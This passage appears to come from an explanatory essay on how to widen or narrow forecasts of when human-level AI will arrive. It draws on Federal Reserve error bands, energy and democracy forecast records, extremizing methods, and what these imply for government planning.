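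Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with government policies that restrict people's freedom. They deliberately put the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions, so they leave out the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. That may be a sensible rule for deciding when a government can impose restrictions, but it isn't a reason to expect human-level AI any later.

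## How much wider should the range be?

Forecasters with a long record can use the size of their past errors to set the width of their ranges, as central banks already do. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so anyone who wants to widen an AI timeline has to use a correction based on forecasts of other things. Those corrections range from almost nothing to a factor of about four.

### Ranges from past errors

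The US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, explain how it estimates the likely error. The Fed gathers 20 years of forecasts from six sources, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of economists. For each forecast horizon, it calculates each source's root mean squared error, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones:

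Root mean squared error = √((1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²)

The Fed averages these figures across the sources, and its range is the policymakers' median forecast plus or minus that average. For unemployment, the typical error grows to about 2 percentage points at the longest horizons, so a forecast of 5% comes with a range of 3% to 7%. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. An 80% range would be 1.28 times as wide, or 2.4% to 7.6%.

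The Fed relies on past errors partly because people usually underestimate their own uncertainty, even after being warned about overconfidence. It can use other forecasters' records because forecasters in the field make similar errors, with correlations typically between 0.85 and 0.98.

These ranges stay centred on the policymakers' forecast, even though past errors did not average zero. Reifschneider and Tulip think that much of the average error came from a few unusual events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. That doesn't explain why forecasts of short-term interest rates had tended to be too high since the mid-1980s. Reifschneider and Tulip don't correct for this either, because they expect forecasters to learn from their mistakes. But the finance chiefs barely widened their ranges after repeated misses, which is a reason to doubt this.

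The method has worked reasonably well. Between 72% and 78% of the policymakers' forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation since late 2007 were off by no more than the typical error. But the ranges depend on which years the Fed uses. Errors in growth and unemployment forecasts were much larger in 1996–2015 than in 1988–2007, because the later period included the financial crisis and the slump that followed. Using a 20-year record with one crisis means assuming that such crises happen every 20 years, a rate that may be too high or too low. Policymakers therefore also state whether they think the outlook is more uncertain than usual.

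Energy forecasters could use the same approach. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a main projection for energy use, production and prices, along with alternative scenarios without stated probabilities. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested the projections published from 2003 to 2014 for 18 quantities. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. A bell curve centred on the main projection, with a spread that matched earlier errors, gave much better results.

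They also tried shifting the projections to correct for their past tendency to be too high or too low. This improved the central forecast for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and household energy use. For the others, the size of past errors predicted future errors better than their direction did.

Political scientists' forecasts needed the opposite correction. Bright Line Watch, a research group, regularly asks political scientists how likely various threats to American democracy are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared their forecasts of 69 such events with what happened. The experts gave the events an average chance of 45%, but only 22% happened. Little used this record to estimate how often events with a given median forecast occur. The correction cuts a 70% forecast to 41% and a 50% forecast to 14%, but hardly changes forecasts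 close to certain.

The correction lowered the median forecast's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10. Giving every event a 22% chance would also have scored 0.17, so the experts' median was no better than the base rate before the correction. The experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were too high. Little seems to have tested the correction on the events used to create it, so it may work less well on new ones.

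This form of discounting requires a record of similar forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applies the correction to new forecasts of whether someone will attempt to undermine democracy, but not to forecasts of whether an attempt would succeed. The experts are probably too pessimistic in those forecasts too, but the bias can't be measured without earlier forecasts of the same type. Forecasts of human-level AI also lack a record that could be used to measure their bias.

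### Stretching an AI timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives a median wait of 10 years for human-level AI, with an 80% range of 5 to 20 years. Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs' 80% ranges for the stock market contained the truth only 36% of the time. If the same is true of the AI forecaster's ranges, and the other 64% of the probability splits evenly, there is a 32% chance that human-level AI arrives within 5 years and a 32% chance that it takes more than 20, instead of 10% for each.

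Finding a new 80% range requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. A common choice is a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre, while the middle 36% extends only 0.47. The forecaster's range should have reached 1.28 standard deviations but reached only 0.47, so:

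Stretching factor = 1.28 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.7

The original range runs from half the median of 10 years to double it. Widening that range by a factor of 2.7 on a logarithmic scale means raising 2 to the power of 2.7, which gives about 6.7. The new range runs from 10 ÷ 6.7 to 10 × 6.7, or 1.5 to 67 years.

| | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| 80% range | 5 to 20 years | 1.5 to 67 years |
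| Chance within 3 years | 1% | 21% |
| Chance of more than 30 years | 2% | 23% |

Stretching the range in ordinary years wouldn't work, because the lower end would be almost four years in the past. Kaack and colleagues used logarithms of energy prices for a similar reason, since a price can rise to five times the forecast but can't fall below zero.

### How reliable is the factor?

The factor of 2.7 comes from the stock market, and we have no reason to think it is the right one for AI. The table applies corrections from other records described earlier to the same forecast.

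| Record | Coverage of 80% ranges | Factor | New 80% range | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest readers, up to one year ahead | 77% | 1.1 | 4.8 to 21 years | 2% |
| Finance chiefs, calmest quarters | 59% | 1.6 | 3.4 to 29 years | 8% |
| Economists, one to two years ahead (worst estimate) | 48% | 2.0 | 2.5 to 40 years | 13% |
| Finance chiefs, 2001–2011 | 36% | 2.7 | 1.5 to 67 years | 21% |
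| Finance chiefs, 2011–2017 | 24% | 4.2 | 0.5 to 183 years | 30% |

The widening factor for the finance chiefs' forecasts varies from 1.6 to 4.2 depending on the period. The only AI forecasts in the table need almost no widening, but they covered a year at most, so they are little help in judging how much to widen a forecast for the 2040s.

The longer-range AI forecasts that Carlini collected look worse. On his question about programming contests, at most half of the 90% ranges can be right, which implies that they should be at least 2.4 times as wide. But that is only one question, and the old long-range forecasts that Muehlhauser examined are too hard to score to supply the missing evidence.

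The assumption of a log-normal curve has little effect on the chance of arrival within three years, but a large effect on the ends of the new 80% range. With a curve that has a sharper peak and fatter tails (a Laplace curve on the same logarithmic scale), 36% coverage implies a factor of 3.6 and an 80% range of 0.8 to 122 years. The chance of arrival within three years is 23%, close to the log-normal figure of 21%. These figures can't differ much because both curves must give a 32% chance of arrival within five years, which follows directly from the coverage. The ends of the range are much less certain because the coverage figure contains no information about what happens that far out.

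### When the range is already wide

A correction for narrow ranges shouldn't be applied to wide ones. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and his 80% range ended sometime after 2050, so the upper end was already at least six times as far away as the median. Stretching that range by 2.7 would move its upper end past 2500, and his record gives no reason to do that.

Combined forecasts from a group are often wide because the members disagree. If all the curves are log-normal with similar widths, and the members' medians also follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, averaging the curves gives:

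Group spread² = individual spread² + spread of the medians²

In the example above, the forecaster's original curve has a spread of 0.54 on the logarithmic scale. A group of forecasters might all have curves this narrow but disagree about the median, with their medians centred on 10 years and two-thirds of them between 3 and 33 years. The spread of the medians is then 1.2, and the spread of the group's combined curve is √(0.54² + 1.2²), or about 1.3. This is 2.4 times as wide as each member's curve, even though no member has widened their own. The group's 80% range is 1.9 to 54 years. Stretching that by a further factor of 2.7 would give a range from about five weeks to a thousand years.

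According to Adamczewski, the combined forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a 20% probability of machines that can do every task by 2031 and an 80% probability by 2110. For the automation of all occupations, the forecast reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Many researchers think full automation by 2100 is almost impossible and many others think it is almost certain, so the average of their probabilities rises very slowly. Adamczewski also found that using the median probability for each year, instead of the average, always produced a narrower curve.

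Because the forecasters disagree, we can't use evidence about individuals' narrow ranges to decide how much to widen the group's. A correction for individual overprecision should widen each person's curve before the curves are averaged. The group's curve could still be too narrow, because the whole group could share a mistake.

### The case for narrowing a group's forecast

Averaged probabilities can also be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving them further from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project did, often makes them more accurate. This is called sharpening or extremizing.

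One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can be far too low but can't be more than one point too high, so the average will be below 99%. Using the median largely avoids this. The other reason, which affects the median too, is that people who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%, even if the group as a whole has most of that information.

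Baron and colleagues sharpen a probability p with this formula:

Sharpened probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power of a. If a is 2, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and if a is below 1, it moves towards 50%.

Baron and colleagues tried this on 80 questions from the project's first year. The best value of a was 2.43 for the average forecast of people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, and 3.08 for that of everyone else. The experts probably needed less sharpening because they thought they were missing less information. Sharpening cut the Brier score by 21% for the experts and 29% for the others, though the researchers chose each value of a to fit those same questions.

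Sharpening an AI timeline narrows its range. With a = 2.43, the researchers' 20% chance of machines doing every task by 2031 falls to 3%, and their 80% chance by 2110 rises to 97%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the argument to averages of numbers, which they would move further from the value people would expect without any specific information. If, before looking at the evidence, AI researchers would have expected a very long wait, this adjustment would make their average date earlier.

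The case for sharpening is weaker for AI timelines than for the tournament. Sharpening makes sense when forecasters have different information, but AI researchers can read the same papers and see the same test results, so much of their disagreement is probably about how to interpret them. Sharpening is also less necessary when individuals are overconfident, and Baron and colleagues later found groups whose forecasts were so extreme that the best value of a was below 1. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* describes a method that can make the average more or less extreme. The method made it less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data.

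That paper also recommends moving forecasts away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. This could reverse the result for AI timelines. If the base rate for human-level AI by 2031 were 5%, sharpening would raise the researchers' 20% instead of lowering it. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that someone has to choose the value of *a*. Past questions can guide that choice in a tournament, but there are no settled forecasts of human-level AI to use here.

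Readers therefore have good reason to widen one confident person's narrow range, but much less reason to widen or narrow a survey's combined curve.

### Planning with a wider range

Widening a range can change a decision even when the median stays the same. Suppose the $1 billion programme in the earlier example, which would prevent $20 billion of harm, would help only if human-level AI arrived within three years. With the original 5-to-20-year range, the chance of that is about 1%, so the expected benefit is only about $0.3 billion. With the stretched range, the chance is 21% and the expected benefit is about $4 billion.

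The 21% is a rough figure. Reifschneider and Tulip warn against using ranges from past errors to estimate the chances of specific events, and a range widened by a borrowed factor is even less reliable. But the programme is worth its cost if the chance is at least 5%, and most of the factors in the earlier table would give a higher chance than that.

Governments also need plans for late arrival, because stretching the range raises the chance of a wait of more than 30 years from 2% to 23%. If a government stopped training doctors because it expected AI to replace them in ten years, a long delay would leave it with a shortage that could take decades to fix. Continuing to train them would waste some money if AI arrived early, but would probably do less harm. A government that planned only for the median would overlook both the $1 billion programme and the shortage of doctors.

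Some preparations are useful no matter when human-level AI arrives. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Experts on the same panel gave only about a 40% chance that most of them would agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed. Plans for dealing with a serious AI accident therefore needn't wait for agreement about timelines.

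Plans also need revising if nothing happens. Suppose five years pass without human-level AI or any other relevant news. The median remaining wait falls from 10 years to about six under the original range, but rises to about 13 under the stretched range, because the very long waits have become more likely. An official who started with a wide range shouldn't assume that human-level AI is five years closer.

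In practice there will be other news, and governments can decide in advance how to respond to it. They might expand a programme if AI begins to complete month-long projects reliably, or if independent evaluators find that AI has doubled the speed of AI research. Choosing the signs early makes it harder to explain them away later. But a sign is only useful if it leaves enough time to act. If a new inspection agency takes three years to set up and the sign is likely to appear one year before human-level AI, an agency started at the sign would be ready two years late. The government could pass the law and train the first inspectors now, and wait for the sign before paying for a full staff.
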